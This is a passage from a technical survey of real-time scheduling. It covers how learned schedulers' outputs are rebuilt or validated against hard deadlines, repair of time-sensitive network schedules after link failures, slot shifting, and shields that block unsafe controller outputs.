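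The network in this study did not choose a computer for each job, so the reconstruction step gave each job to whichever computer could start it earliest. This works well in the five-task example if bottom levels set the order. T3 then goes to computer A, where it can start at 10 ms without waiting for a message. T5 follows it there, and the schedule ends at 60 ms. If the planner ranks T2 above T3, T2 starts on computer A at 10 ms and T3 goes to another computer. The schedule then ends at 62 ms and misses a 61 ms deadline that the bottom-level order would have met.

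Lua and colleagues call their schedules correct by construction, and their written description of the method supports this. However, their published pseudocode adds a job's successors to the ready list as soon as that job is scheduled, without checking whether they have other predecessors. A job that needs data from two others could then get a start time before one of them has an end time. The mistake would not show up in the five-task graph, because none of its tasks has more than one predecessor. The program used in the experiments may well include the missing check, but anyone who implements the method from the paper has to add it.

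The following year, Lua, Zhang and colleagues turned to graph neural networks, which can take irregular structures such as task graphs as input, in *GNN Link Prediction for Time-Triggered Systems* (2023). By 2025 the group was also using random forests and other kinds of network to produce priorities. The reconstruction step could stay the same because it accepts priorities from any source.

### Three versions for three situations

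The 2025 reconstruction paper by Alshaer and colleagues describes three versions of this step. Which one runs depends on what has just happened.

*Temporal recovery* handles tasks that finish early. It leaves everything before the event unchanged, takes new priorities from the learned scheduler and recalculates the remaining start times. It assigns each remaining task to the end system with the least work, which balances the load but can lengthen the schedule. In the five-task example, with bottom levels as priorities, this rule puts T3 on B, T2 on C and then T5 back on A, which has only 10 ms of work so far. T3's data takes another 2 ms to reach A, so T5 ends at 64 ms.

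*Failure recovery* produces the emergency schedule that runs right after a processor fails. While building each schedule, the reconstruction program saves its internal variables for every time step. After a failure, it loads the variables saved for that moment, leaves the tasks that have already run unchanged, and places the remaining ones on the surviving end systems. Its built-in rules order these tasks by bottom level and assign each to the least-loaded end system, so it needs no neural network.

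*Full reconstruction* then builds the longer-term schedule from scratch. It uses the updated task graph, the updated list of working hardware, and priorities and placements from either the learned scheduler or the built-in rules. For each task, it calculates message times, checks for collisions and adjusts the task's start time. It also saves the variables that the next failure recovery will need.

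In a companion paper, Alshaer and colleagues specify the 32-bit message that the scheduler receives about an event. It encodes the event's type and size (such as how early a task finished), the affected task, the time and the failed hardware.

The paper describes the three algorithms in fairly general terms. The last step of full reconstruction is to find and resolve any remaining violations of precedence or safety, but the paper doesn't explain how. No such violations can remain if the program places only ready tasks in free slots, but otherwise resolving them is the hardest part of the reconstruction.

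The algorithms also don't check whether tasks meet their deadlines. Their task table lists each task's predecessors, successors, worst-case execution time and message size, but no deadline. They output a timetable and its makespan, and a final step scores the schedule for length, balance of work or energy use.

In the companion paper, the system checks for missed deadlines only at the end of a schedule cycle. A miss triggers retraining of the learned scheduler, but by then at least one late schedule has already run. A validator has to check a schedule against its deadlines before the schedule runs.

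A reconstruction step that enforces precedence and prevents collisions can still produce schedules that miss their deadlines. In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers took 1,000 random schedules for each of five task counts and added ten early-completion events to each, which made 50,000 problems. Before retraining, every schedule rebuilt by this step missed its deadline. After retraining, the schedules met the deadlines on the held-out problems. That test was fairly easy, because each held-out problem was a variation of a schedule that had supplied nine training problems. The experiment was meant to test retraining, so the 100% failure rate is little evidence of how often schedules would miss deadlines in normal use.

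### How fast is reconstruction?

The reconstruction paper by Alshaer and colleagues gives average times for several experiments. The first three columns of times show reconstruction with different goals.

| Tasks | Short makespan (ms) | Balanced work (ms) | Low energy (ms) | Failure recovery (ms) | Saved variables (KB) | Version with 13 threads (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0012 | 0.038 | 0.021 | 0.18 | 2.58 | 2.1 |
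| 10 | – | – | – | – | – | 4.1 |
| 15 | – | – | – | 0.71 | 60 | – |
| 20 | – | – | – | – | – | 13.1 |
| 30 | – | – | – | 3.36 | 112 | 21.0 |
| 50 | 0.51 | 18.8 | 26.6 | 15.57 | 174 | 38.9 |
| 100 | – | – | – | – | 918 | – |

These times are promising for small systems. Recovering 50 tasks takes 15.57 ms on average, which would fit into many control cycles, and the memory needed is modest up to that size. But a real-time system has to reserve enough time for the slowest case, because a single late schedule is enough to miss a deadline. The paper reports only averages, over 1,000 runs per size for failure recovery, and a program that averages 15 ms may occasionally take 50 ms.

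Some differences between the columns are hard to explain. According to the paper, only the final scoring step changes with the goal. Yet at 50 tasks, the low-energy version takes over 50 times as long as the short-makespan version, so nearly all of its time would have to go into calculating an energy score. A validator could skip that score, because it doesn't affect whether the schedule is valid. Failure recovery also takes about 30 times as long as the short-makespan version at 50 tasks, although the saved variables are supposed to make it faster.

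Parallel processing doesn't clearly help either. At 50 tasks, the version with 13 threads has the longest average time in the table. The paper gives no time for the same program on one thread, so the speed-up is unknown. Doubling the number of tasks from 10 to 20 more than tripled the time, although the paper describes its growth as linear.

Alshaer and colleagues' measurements don't support their claim that recovery time and storage grow exponentially, which would be a serious problem for larger systems. With exponential growth, every ten additional tasks would multiply the recovery time by the same factor. The measured factor falls from 3.9 between 5 and 15 tasks to 2.8 between 15 and 30, and to 2.2 between 30 and 50. A cubic formula, 0.16 + n³/8,000 milliseconds for n tasks, comes within a fifth of all four measurements. Four points can't establish a formula, but they fit the polynomial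 growth expected from list scheduling. Storage stays at roughly 3.5 to 4 KB per task from 15 to 50 tasks, then jumps to 9 KB per task at 100. The jump may reflect a real trend or a peculiarity of the larger test.

The paper also doesn't report how often the learned scheduler's output needed correction. Priorities can't be invalid in the way a timetable can, so it would be more useful to know how often the rebuilt schedules met their deadlines, and how often a different order or placement would have met a deadline that the rebuilt schedule missed. Without these figures, the experiments show that reconstruction can be fast on average, but not how often it would prevent a vehicle from needing its fallback.

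### Repairing only the damaged part

When a single network link fails, most of the timetable is still valid, so rebuilding all of it would change many devices unnecessarily. A group at Mälardalen University in Sweden has worked on repairing only the affected part. This work involves no learned planner, but the task is much the same because the network needs a valid timetable to replace the invalid one within milliseconds.

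*Schedule Reparability* (Pozo, Rodriguez-Navas and Hansson, 2018) describes a method that first finds a detour around the failed link. The method then tries to fit the affected frames into free slots on the detour without moving any other frames. If this fails, it makes a second and final attempt in which the frames already using the detour can also move.

Their small example shows why a repair can fail even when the network has plenty of free time. Four frames share a cycle of eight slots, and the original schedule packs them as tightly as possible at the start. Then a link fails, and two of the frames have to cross two links instead of one. The times for the rest of their route stay the same, so each frame has only one slot to cross both links, one after the other. The repair fails for both frames, although no link is in use for more than four of the eight slots.

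The researchers then spread the same frames over the whole cycle. With more time between one link and the next, the second attempt succeeded after changing six transmission times. When they also left gaps between different frames on the same link, the first attempt succeeded with only four changes. List scheduling always takes the earliest free slot, so it packs frames together. A timetable rebuilt this way may be short, but it can be harder to repair after the next failure.

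Pozo and colleagues measure this property as *reparability*, the share of failures their method can repair among those for which a valid schedule exists. With 50 frames and spread-out schedules, the method repaired all single-link failures and about 90% or more of the double and triple failures, in tens of milliseconds. For tightly packed schedules in the smaller test network, many repairs needed the second attempt, and repair took close to one second on average.

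Their next design, *Self-Healing Protocol*, removes the central computer. The device at the receiving end of the failed link detects missing frames and sends out a search for the sender, which in turn finds a detour. The sender then coordinates the repair by dividing the time between each affected frame's earliest and latest permitted transmission equally among the links of the detour. Each device on the detour schedules the frames on its own link. It tries each frame at the start of the permitted time and moves it past any frame in the way until it fits or the time runs out.

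This last rule is an important difference from plain list scheduling because it makes the time limit part of the search. If a frame doesn't fit before its deadline, the device reports a failure.

When all devices have succeeded, the sender sets a common time for switching to the new slots. After this quick patch, a slower optimisation spreads the frames out again to prepare for the next failure. In rare cases, another link fails just as the sender announces the switching time, and some devices may switch while others keep the old slots. The designers estimate that acknowledgements reduce the probability of this to about one in a billion, assuming that links fail independently.

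The third design, *Semi-Distributed Self-Healing Protocol for Online Schedule Repair after Network Failures*, assigns the repair to a few powerful switches that have the schedules of all devices around them. These switches can choose a better detour, sometimes bypassing one end of the failed link, and can also repair the schedule when an ordinary switch fails.

The next table compares the success rates with 250 frames in networks of 3, 8 and 24 switches. All the methods handled every failure of a single link.

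| Network | Failed links | Full rescheduling | Local repair from a central computer | Distributed repair | Semi-distributed repair with better detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 96.8% | 90.1% | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Small | 3 | 90.5% | 72.9% | 72.1% | 82.3% |
| Large | 2 | 98.6% | 98.1% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Large | 3 | 95.7% | 93.3% | 93.1% | 94.9% |
| Extra large | 2 | 98.7% | 92.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% |

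Full rescheduling fails only when no valid schedule exists, but it takes minutes. Distributed repair does almost as well as repair from a central computer. The choice of detour makes a bigger difference than the choice between distributed and central repair, especially in the small network, where few alternatives exist. Heavier traffic also makes repair harder. In the small network with three failed links, the central method repaired only 81% of the repairable cases with 250 frames, compared with about 90% in the earlier tests with 50. Repairs became difficult once links were in use more than 50% of the time, and regularly failed above 60%.

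Distributed patching took less than 40 ms in the large network, but more than 240 ms in the small one with over 200 frames. The later semi-distributed version took about 2 ms for a failed link and at most 10 ms for a failed switch. Part of this improvement may come from the programming language, because the researchers wrote the distributed patching program in Python and the semi-distributed one in C, which is usually much faster. Both sets of times come from simulations on a laptop. The semi-distributed design also assumes that its powerful switches never fail.

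This version also has a learned component, a classifier that predicts which failures would take longest to repair. The switches prepare solutions for these failures while the network is idle. The classifier, which was about 90% accurate, also helps choose the detour. A poor prediction may delay the repair or lead to a detour on which the repair fails, but it can't put an invalid schedule into use, because a separate program still has to find a valid slot for every frame.

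### A test on an aircraft network

A more recent comparison, *Embedded Reconfiguration of TSN* (Gracia, Torres-Macías and colleagues, 2026), uses a public benchmark modelled on an aircraft network, with 5 switches, 15 end systems and 241 streams (repeating messages) in eight classes of importance. The paper's method first removes the affected streams and frees the slots they held on working links. It then reschedules these streams one at a time, the most important first, without moving any others. An exact solver finds the best available times for each stream and path.

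Each of the eight possible single-link failures disrupted 35 to 51 streams, and the method restored all the affected streams within 4.4 seconds. That would be far too slow for a brake network without a backup. The aircraft's critical computers are also connected to a second, separate network, so they can keep communicating during the repair.

Another entry for the same benchmark, by Bujosa, Ashjaei and Mubeen, restored scheduled traffic in about 2.5 ms. According to Gracia and colleagues, it relied on backup paths computed in advance, which the rules did not allow, and had no schedule after two of the eight failures. A third entry, by Boyer and colleagues, built spare time into the original schedule, much as the Mälardalen group does. New streams could then use existing slots without changing the switches' gate tables, but the spare time lowered network use in normal operation.

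Gracia and colleagues also tried a much harder case, in which four links fail at once and the five switches form a single chain. The failures affected 139 streams. In about five seconds, the method restored 104 of them, including every stream in the three most important classes, and lost the other 35.

They then added a last resort that removes less important streams to make room. It removed 32 and later restored 31, for a net gain of six streams. One stream in the fourth-highest class still had no slot, because it competed for crowded links with another stream of the same class that the method had already placed. List scheduling has the same weakness, since it never reconsiders a task it has placed. Gracia and colleagues suggest scheduling such competing streams together, which would make the search harder and probably slower.

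## How can a learned scheduler be used without risking a hard deadline?

A timetable rebuilt by list scheduling can still be too long, and the validator must then use the reference schedule anyway. Blanco and colleagues instead start from the reference schedule and let a learned scheduler replace it one short stretch at a time. The validator lets a stretch run only if the system could return to the reference schedule afterwards and still meet every hard deadline.

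The design is for several neural networks that share several AI accelerators, which are chips built for neural-network calculations. One run of a network is a job, and the network's layers are the tasks in its task graph. Hard jobs, which in a car might include detecting obstacles for the brakes, repeat at fixed periods. Soft jobs arrive unpredictably from different clients, such as robots or sensors. A hard task always runs to its end once it has started. The system can cancel a soft task partway, but the task must then restart from the beginning.

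### The reference schedule and the learned scheduler

Engineers build the reference schedule for the hard jobs alone, using worst-case execution times (WCETs). They can use any method, because a deterministic program then checks that the schedule respects precedence and meets the deadlines. One method in the experiments assigns tasks in deadline order, giving each to the accelerator that would finish it first. To add a hard task later, the system tries to build a new reference schedule that includes it, and refuses the task if it can't.

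The learned scheduler runs every 5 ms in the main experiments. Its input describes each task that is ready to start, including its deadline, waiting time, execution time on each accelerator and whether the task is hard or soft. For soft tasks, it also includes how many of the client's deadlines the system has met so far. For each task, a neural network produces one priority and a score for every accelerator. A simple program then turns these numbers into a timetable. Whenever an accelerator becomes free, it starts the highest-priority task assigned to it.

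The network learns by trial and error in simulation. It gains 0.01 points when soft work meets its deadline, loses 0.11 when soft work misses, and loses 30 for each missed hard deadline, which is more than 270 times the soft penalty. This teaches the network to avoid hard misses, but even good training can't rule them out, so the validator tests every proposal.

### Where a stretch ends

The validator sets a separate end time for a stretch on each accelerator, because some accelerators would be in the middle of a hard task if the stretch ended on all of them at once. Blanco and colleagues call this list of end times a *machine-wise cut*.

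To find the cut on each machine, the validator starts from a common horizon. This is the current time plus one scheduling period, plus an upper bound on the time needed to plan, check and start the work. If the reference schedule has a hard task running on a machine at the horizon, the cut on that machine is when the task ends. Otherwise, the cut is the horizon.

In this example, two machines run three hard tasks, u, v and w. Task v needs data from u, while w is independent. The deadlines are 9 ms for w and 10 ms for v. The table shows the reference schedule and two proposals for replacing its first part.

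| Schedule | Machine 1 (ms) | Machine 2 (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | u 0–4, w 5–9 | v 7–10 |
| Proposal A | w 0–4, u 4–8 | no hard task yet |
| Proposal B | soft work 0–1, u 1–5, w 5–9 | no hard task yet |

Suppose the horizon is at 6 ms. At that time in the reference schedule, machine 1 is running w, which finishes at 9 ms, and machine 2 is idle, so the cut is (9, 6). A common cut for both machines would interrupt w if placed at 6 ms, or v if placed at 9 ms.

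The definitions need symbols for both schedules. Let s(v), f(v) and m(v) be the start time, end time and machine of task v in the proposal. The capitals S(v), F(v) and M(v) stand for the same things in the reference schedule, and c(i) is the cut on machine i. The *prefix* of a schedule is the set of hard tasks that end no later than the cut on their own machine. The prefixes of the proposal and the reference schedule are

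P = {v : f(v) ≤ c(m(v))} and R = {v : F(v) ≤ c(M(v))}.

In the example, R contains u and w but not v, which ends at 10 ms, after its machine's cut at 6 ms.

A cut is *clean* for a schedule if no hard task is running across it. For the proposal, this means that no hard task v has

s(v) < c(m(v)) < f(v).

The validator always chooses a cut that is clean for the reference schedule. It must still check that the cut is clean for the proposal, and it rejects the proposal if it isn't. Soft tasks don't affect whether a cut is clean, because the system cancels any that are still running at the cut.

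### The four conditions

A proposal with a clean cut must also meet four conditions. The example shows what could go wrong without each of them.

1. The prefix must be valid. It has to pass the usual checks for suitable machines and overlaps, and no task may run on two machines at once. If v is in P and needs data from u, then u must also be in P, and f(u) ≤ s(v). This condition rules out running u at 0–4 ms and v at 3–6 ms, because v would start before its data exists.

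2. Finished jobs must be on time. If a task v in P has no successors, then f(v) ≤ d(v), where d(v) is the deadline of its job. Suppose u were a separate job with a deadline of 5 ms. Proposal A would finish both u and w before the cut at 9 ms, but u would end 3 ms late.

3. The proposal must finish everything that the reference schedule finishes before the cut. In symbols, R ⊆ P. If machine 1 ran u at 0–4 ms and soft work at 4–9 ms, w's slot in the reference schedule would have passed without w having run.

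4. The proposal must not delay a task that comes after the cut. If u is in P, v is not, and v needs data from u, then f(u) ≤ S(v). The data must be ready when v's slot in the reference schedule begins.

Condition 1 doesn't mention release times because Blanco and colleagues give their scheduler only tasks that are ready. With an untrusted planner, it makes sense to check release times as well. Otherwise, the planner could schedule the processing of a camera image before the camera has taken it.

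Proposal A runs w at 0–4 ms and u at 4–8 ms. The two tasks don't overlap, both end before the cut at 9 ms, w meets its deadline, and everything in R finishes. The proposal fails only condition 4, because u ends at 8 ms and v's slot starts at 7 ms. If v waited until 8 ms, it would end at 11 ms and miss its deadline by 1 ms.

Proposal B runs soft work first, then u at 1–5 ms and w at 5–9 ms. The data for v is ready at 5 ms, 2 ms before v's slot, and w ends at its deadline. All four conditions hold, so the validator accepts the proposal even though u ends 1 ms later than in the reference schedule.

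Blanco and colleagues also mention a simpler and stricter version of condition 4, in which u must end no later than it does in the reference schedule. This version is safe too, because u always ends before v starts in the reference schedule. But it would reject proposal B, where u ends at 5 instead of 4.

### Why an accepted proposal is safe

Blanco and colleagues prove that the system can follow the proposal up to the cut and the reference schedule after it without missing a hard deadline, if the reference schedule meets every hard deadline, the cut is clean for both schedules, and the proposal satisfies the four conditions.

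The proof combines the two schedules. The hard tasks in P run at their proposed times, and every other hard task runs in its reference slot. The system skips the reference slots of tasks it has already finished, so each hard task runs exactly once. The remaining step is to show that the combined schedule has no overlaps, breaks no precedence constraint and misses no deadline.

Overlaps could only occur between the two parts, because each part is valid by itself. Let x be a task that has not run by the cut, so x is not in P. By condition 3, x is not in R either, so its reference slot ends after the cut on its machine. Since the cut is clean for the reference schedule, that slot cannot begin before the cut:

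S(x) ≥ c(M(x)).

Every task in P ends no later than the cut on its machine, so it cannot overlap with x. No other hard task can overlap with x either, because the cut is also clean for the proposal.

For precedence, take any two tasks where v needs data from u. There are four cases.

| Task u | Task v | Why the order is correct |
|---|---|---|
| in P | in P | condition 1 requires f(u) ≤ s(v) |
| in P | not in P | condition 4 requires f(u) ≤ S(v) |
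| not in P | not in P | both keep their reference times |
| not in P | in P | condition 1 rules this case out |

We only need to check deadlines for tasks without successors, because every other task must end before one of these. If such a task is in P, it meets its deadline by condition 2. If it isn't, it runs in its reference slot, which also meets the deadline.

The proof doesn't use any property of the learned scheduler, so it holds for any planner, even one that produces random timetables. It does assume that no task exceeds its worst-case execution time (WCET).

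### From one stretch to the whole run

The scheduler makes a new proposal every few milliseconds, so the guarantee has to hold from one proposal to the next. Blanco and colleagues show by induction that, whenever the scheduler starts planning, all unfinished hard tasks can still meet their deadlines by running in their reference slots.

This is true at the start because the reference schedule meets every hard deadline. Suppose it is true at some planning time. If the validator accepts the next proposal, then by the theorem the remaining hard tasks can still use their reference slots after the cut. If the validator rejects it, the system runs the reference slots up to the cut, and the later slots remain available. In both cases the claim is true at the next planning time, and by induction at every later one.

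In the example, only v remains after proposal B. Its data has been ready since 5 ms, and its reference slot from 7 to 10 ms is still free. The scheduler may propose running v earlier, at 6–9 ms. If it proposes something unsafe instead, v runs in its reference slot.

Hard tasks often finish in less than their worst-case execution time (WCET). Finishing early can't make an accepted stretch unsafe, because the conditions only limit how late a task may end. Later proposals can use the time saved. But during a fallback, the system keeps each slot for its full length even if the task finishes early.

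### Safe proposals that the test rejects

The four conditions are sufficient for safety, but not necessary, because the validator considers only one way to continue, namely the reference schedule.

Suppose v's deadline were 12 ms instead of 10 ms. After proposal A, v could run at 8–11 ms and meet it. The test would still reject the proposal, because condition 4 compares the end of u with v's reserved start at 7 ms and doesn't use v's deadline.

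Finishing a task early can also lead to a rejection. Suppose a proposal keeps u and w at their reference times but runs v at 4–7 ms, right after u. Every task would end on time, and v would end 3 ms earlier than in the reference schedule. But v would still be running at machine 2's cut at 6 ms, so the cut would not be clean. The scheduler has to propose v in the next stretch instead.

A rejection discards all soft work in the stretch, even on machines where nothing was wrong. If proposal A had also included 6 ms of soft work on machine 2, the system would lose that work because of the order of u and w on machine 1, and machine 2 would stay idle until v starts at 7 ms. A validator that could repair proposals might avoid this loss by swapping u and w and retesting the result. With u at 0–4 ms and w at 4–8 ms, all four conditions hold.

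A reference schedule with later slots can also reduce unnecessary rejections. It leaves more time for other work, because tasks before the cut can end later without delaying those after it. Blanco and colleagues therefore let engineers shift the whole reference schedule later by a fixed amount, until one task starts at the latest time its deadline permits. In the example, w already ends at its deadline, so the schedule can't move.

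### Soft deadlines met in simulation

Blanco and colleagues tested the design in a simulator with six accelerators of two types, each type in two sizes. The jobs came from three image-classification networks (AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNet50) and one object-detection network (YOLO-v2). Soft jobs arrived at random, following a pattern based on Google's data centres, with an average gap of 40 ms at moderate load and 10 ms at high load. Each client had a target of meeting 70%, 80% or 90% of its soft deadlines.

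The strongest competitor at high load was an earlier learned scheduler from the same group, described in *Towards Fair and Firm Real-Time Scheduling in DNN Multi-Tenant Multi-Accelerator Systems* (Russo, Blanco and colleagues, 2024). It was designed to meet the different expectations of individual cloud customers. Another competitor calculates how much time the hard tasks can spare and lets a soft task start only if the whole task fits in that time. A third places soft tasks in the gaps of a fixed schedule of hard tasks.

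| Scheduler | Soft deadlines met, moderate load (%) | Soft deadlines met, high load (%) | Worst-served client, moderate load (%) | Worst-served client, high load (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanco and colleagues | 98.29 | 81.41 | 90.32 | 62.05 |
| Russo and colleagues | 92.70 | 59.50 | 75.59 | 30.19 |
| Calculated spare time | 96.75 | – | 82.93 | 1.94 |
| Gaps in a fixed schedule | – | 50.74 | – | 0.00 |
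| First come, first served | – | 15.27 | – | – |

At moderate load, several methods do well. At high load, the new scheduler meets 81.41% of soft deadlines, almost 22 percentage points more than the best competitor, and spreads service much more evenly. The method that fills gaps in a fixed schedule meets about half of the deadlines overall, but serves some clients very well and others not at all. The new scheduler still misses at least one client's target, because its worst-served client gets 62.05% and the lowest target is 70%.

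No admitted hard job missed its deadline in any run that used the test. Blanco and colleagues rightly treat this result as a check of their program, because the deadline guarantee comes from the theorem.

Most of the competing schedulers offered no guarantee for hard deadlines in this setting, so the researchers put them behind the same test. This shows that the validator works with different schedulers, but it complicates the comparison. A scheduler loses its soft work each time it fails the test, even if it handles soft jobs well, so part of the 22-point lead may come from fewer rejections.

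The researchers measured how often each planner's proposals failed the test. They describe their own scheduler's fallback rate as very low and attribute this to its training. The scheduler's input identifies the tasks with hard deadlines, and the large penalty teaches it to finish them on time.

Without the test, most of the competing schedulers missed a substantial share of hard deadlines, while the new scheduler met 99.8% of hard deadlines and 81.4% of soft ones. It met practically the same share of soft deadlines with the test in this simulation. But 99.8% is far too low for safety-critical work without the test. At that rate, a hard job that runs every 20 ms misses one deadline in 500, or one every ten seconds on average.

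In a further experiment with 20 other reference schedules, the share of soft deadlines met at high load stayed between 80.39% and 81.93%. This suggests that the scheduler doesn't depend on one carefully chosen reference schedule. However, the alternatives were learned schedulers with adjustments and added noise, so the experiment may not cover very different designs.

The other experiment varied how often the scheduler runs. The researchers trained one network with a period of 5 ms and then ran it with other periods. For comparison, they trained a separate network for each period.

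| Scheduling period (ms) | Soft deadlines met, network trained at 5 ms (%) | Soft deadlines met, network trained at this period (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.73 | 25.69 |
| 1 | 76.84 | 27.92 |
| 1.25 | 69.45 | 46.82 |
| 2.5 | 74.96 | 48.79 |
| 5 | 81.40 | 81.40 |
| 10 | 71.12 | 62.81 |

A short period lets the scheduler react sooner to new jobs, but planning takes up a larger share of the time. A short period also makes training harder, because fewer tasks finish within each period and the network gets less feedback. At every other period, the network trained at 5 ms did better than the one trained for that period. Its results go up and down without a clear pattern, so differences of a few points between settings probably mean little. The 22-point lead is much larger, but it comes from simulations with four networks, and the researchers had to adapt several of the competing methods to their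 setting.

### Transfer schedulability

The idea of comparing a running schedule with a reference schedule comes from *transfer schedulability*, a single-processor method that Willemsen and colleagues published in 2025. Prosa, a library of computer-checked proofs about real-time scheduling, includes a proof of the main result in *Transfer Schedulability for Ideal Uniprocessors*.

The method ensures that no job ends later at runtime than in the reference schedule. If the reference schedule meets every deadline, the running system does too. Comparing end times would reveal a late job only once it is already late, so the method uses an equivalent rule that the system can check in advance.

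Take two times, t₁ and t₂. A job is critical if the reference schedule finishes it by t₂ but the running system hasn't finished it by t₁. The interval between the two times has no slack if the critical jobs need all of it:

total remaining time of the critical jobs = t₂ − t₁.

At the start of every such interval, the processor must run a critical job. At all other times, it may do something else.

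The proof assumes that the system follows this rule but a job is unfinished at the time t₂ when the reference schedule has finished it. Some interval ending at t₂ has no slack from its start onward, so by the rule the processor runs a critical job throughout it. The remaining work is exactly as long as the interval, so all the critical jobs, including the late one, are finished at t₂, which contradicts the assumption.

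The rule and the four conditions give different results for machine 1 in the earlier example. The reference schedule finishes u at 4 ms, and u takes 4 ms, so u has no slack and must start immediately. The rule therefore rejects proposal B, which runs soft work at 0–1 ms. After u ends, w needs 4 ms and has until 9 ms, which leaves 1 ms for soft work, so the soft work can run at 4–5 ms.

The four conditions are more flexible here because they allow u to end later than in the reference schedule, as long as the task that needs its data isn't delayed. The single-processor rule, however, needs no cuts and can respond at every moment. If the actual running times are known, it is also exact, meaning that breaking it always makes some job later than in the reference schedule. With WCETs, the rule still guarantees the result but may be stricter than necessary, because it can't take into account in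 advance the time freed when a job ends early.

A single total for slack isn't enough for several machines, as the earlier example of three 6-unit jobs on two processors showed. Blanco and colleagues therefore use the reference schedule's individual slots instead of adding up the spare time.

### Older methods for using spare time

Engineers looked for ways to use the spare time in fixed schedules long before learned schedulers existed. Blanco and colleagues cite 1992 work on *slack stealing*, in which unplanned tasks use processor time that the planned ones can spare. A similar method for time-triggered systems, called *slot shifting*, dates from 1995. Fohler's *Joint Scheduling of Distributed Complex Periodic and Hard Aperiodic Tasks* described how to move planned tasks within a schedule table to make room for others. The planned tasks can run on several computers and exchange data.

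*Revisiting Slot-Shifting's Offline Acceptance Test for Sporadic Tasks* (Alkoudsi, Isovic and Fohler, 2025) explains how slot-shifting works. Each planned task gets a time window instead of a fixed start. An offline program divides the schedule table into intervals and calculates how many slots remain free in each if the planned tasks run as late as possible. When an unplanned task arrives, the system checks whether enough free slots remain before its deadline. If it accepts the task, it updates the number of free slots as work proceeds.

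A cautious test can reject safe work here too. In an example from Alkoudsi and colleagues, a planned task needs four slots in every eight-slot cycle. Engineers want to add a task that needs one slot and must finish within four slots of its arrival. Its arrivals are unpredictable, but at least four slots apart. The original test assumes that the planned task runs as late as possible, in the last four slots of the cycle. If the new task arrives just as those slots begin, no slot is free before its deadline, so the test rejects it.

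In reality, the planned task would start immediately when nothing else is waiting and finish after four slots, leaving the next four free. The two tasks together need at most 75% of the processor's time, and the scheduler can always meet both deadlines. Alkoudsi and colleagues show how to make the test exact by calculating when the planned task would actually have run before each possible arrival. According to experiments they cite, the exact test takes about as long as the original. But it applies to independent tasks on one processor and doesn't solve the harder problem of several accelerators and tasks that need each other's data.

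Another approach removes unsafe choices before the scheduler starts learning. *Safe Learning for Near Optimal Scheduling* (2020) models all the situations that can arise with a set of hard and soft tasks, and the choices available in each. An algorithm deletes every choice after which the scheduler could no longer guarantee all hard deadlines. The scheduler then learns using only the remaining choices, so it never has to discard a rejected plan. But this requires building and analysing the model first, and such models grow quickly with the number of tasks.

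Even with unsafe choices removed, the remaining schedules can perform poorly, so the scheduler still has to learn which ones are better. In the paper's example, a soft job arrives every three time units, and missing its deadline incurs a 10-point penalty. One safe schedule runs only the hard task and misses every soft deadline, for an average penalty of 10/3 points per time unit.

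## How do shields correct individual outputs in time?

A validator receives every start time in a timetable in advance, but when a controller chooses one output at a time, the validator receives only the current one. An output that breaks no rule now may make a later violation unavoidable. A shield is a validator for outputs chosen one at a time. Its designers use a model of the system and a formal safety rule to work out beforehand which outputs leave a safe way to continue.

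### A game against the environment

Shield synthesis treats safe control as a game between the controller and its environment. In each turn, the controller chooses an output, and the environment then determines the result from those the model allows. The controller wins if the system never enters an unsafe state. A winning strategy must work even if every result is the worst the model allows, so it also works in any real environment that stays within the model.

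Suppose a car approaches a wall on a road divided into equal cells. Its speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. In each step the controller raises the speed by one, keeps it or lowers it by one, and the car then moves that many cells. The road is slippery, so a moving car may slide one cell further. The synthesis program starts with every state in which the car hasn't hit the wall and, in rounds, removes those from which the controller can't guarantee that the car will avoid it.

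1. At speed 3, the hardest braking lowers the speed to 2 and moves the car up to 3 cells. With 2 free cells or fewer, every choice may end in a crash, so the program removes these states. For the same reason it removes speed 2 with fewer than 2 free cells.
2. At speed 3 with 3 or 4 free cells, braking prevents a crash in this step. But if the car slides, it ends up at speed 2 with 0 or 1 free cells, and the program has already removed those states. It therefore removes these as well.
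3. The next round finds nothing more to remove, and the program stops.

The remaining states form the *winning region*, from which the controller can keep the car safe forever. The car needs at least 5 free cells at speed 3, at least 2 at speed 2, and none at lower speeds.

The shield allows an output only if all its possible results lie in the winning region. At speed 2 with 6 free cells, speeding up could leave the car at speed 3 with only 2 free cells. The shield blocks this output, even though the car wouldn't hit the wall in this step. Staying at speed 2 leaves at least 3 free cells, which is enough at that speed, and braking is also safe.

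Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, call such a strategy maximally permissive. It disables an output only when allowing that output would make safety impossible to guarantee. The slow computation happens offline, so while the car drives, the shield only has to look up the current state in a table.

### Offering safe choices or correcting unsafe ones

Two kinds of shield can use the same table. A *pre-shield* gives the planner a list of safe outputs before the planner chooses one. A *post-shield* receives the planner's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. In the example, a pre-shield lists "keep the speed" and "brake", while a post-shield leaves either of these unchanged and replaces "speed up" with one of them.

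A pre-shield leaves the choice to the planner, which usually has more information about the task, but the planner must be able to use the shield's list of safe outputs. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes TempestPy, a tool that passes this list to the learning program as a mask that rules out unsafe outputs. An untrusted planner might ignore the mask, so a validator should still check its output.

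A post-shield works with any planner, but its designers must choose what replaces an unsafe output. Pranger and Könighofer list several options, including a fixed output such as braking, the least risky output, and the safe output that the learned controller rates highest. The last option should interfere least with the task. A poor rating can reduce performance but not safety, because the shield chooses only among safe outputs.

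In some systems, no output rules out every possible accident. TempestPy can then calculate a risk for each output a in each state s:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p(s′).

The sum covers all possible next states s′. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′, and p(s′) is the lowest probability of a later violation that any strategy can achieve from there. The shield permits outputs whose risk is below a threshold, which is 5% over 15 steps in the paper's code example. If every output's risk exceeds the threshold, the shield permits the least risky one.

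This guarantee is much weaker than the one in the wall example because the threshold applies to each decision separately. A planner that took an independent 5% risk 14 times would have more than a 50% chance of at least one violation. For hard requirements, the tool can replace the probabilities with an opponent's moves, which restores the worst-case game.

### Outputs with deadlines

In a real-time system, a rule may require an output by a deadline, so producing no output can also break the rule. Bloem, Jensen and colleagues (2020) extended shields to such rules in *It's Time to Play Safe*.

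Each rule is a *timed automaton*, a diagram of modes and the transitions between them, with clocks that all run at the same rate. A transition may require certain clock values and may reset a clock to zero. A mode may limit how long the system can stay in it.

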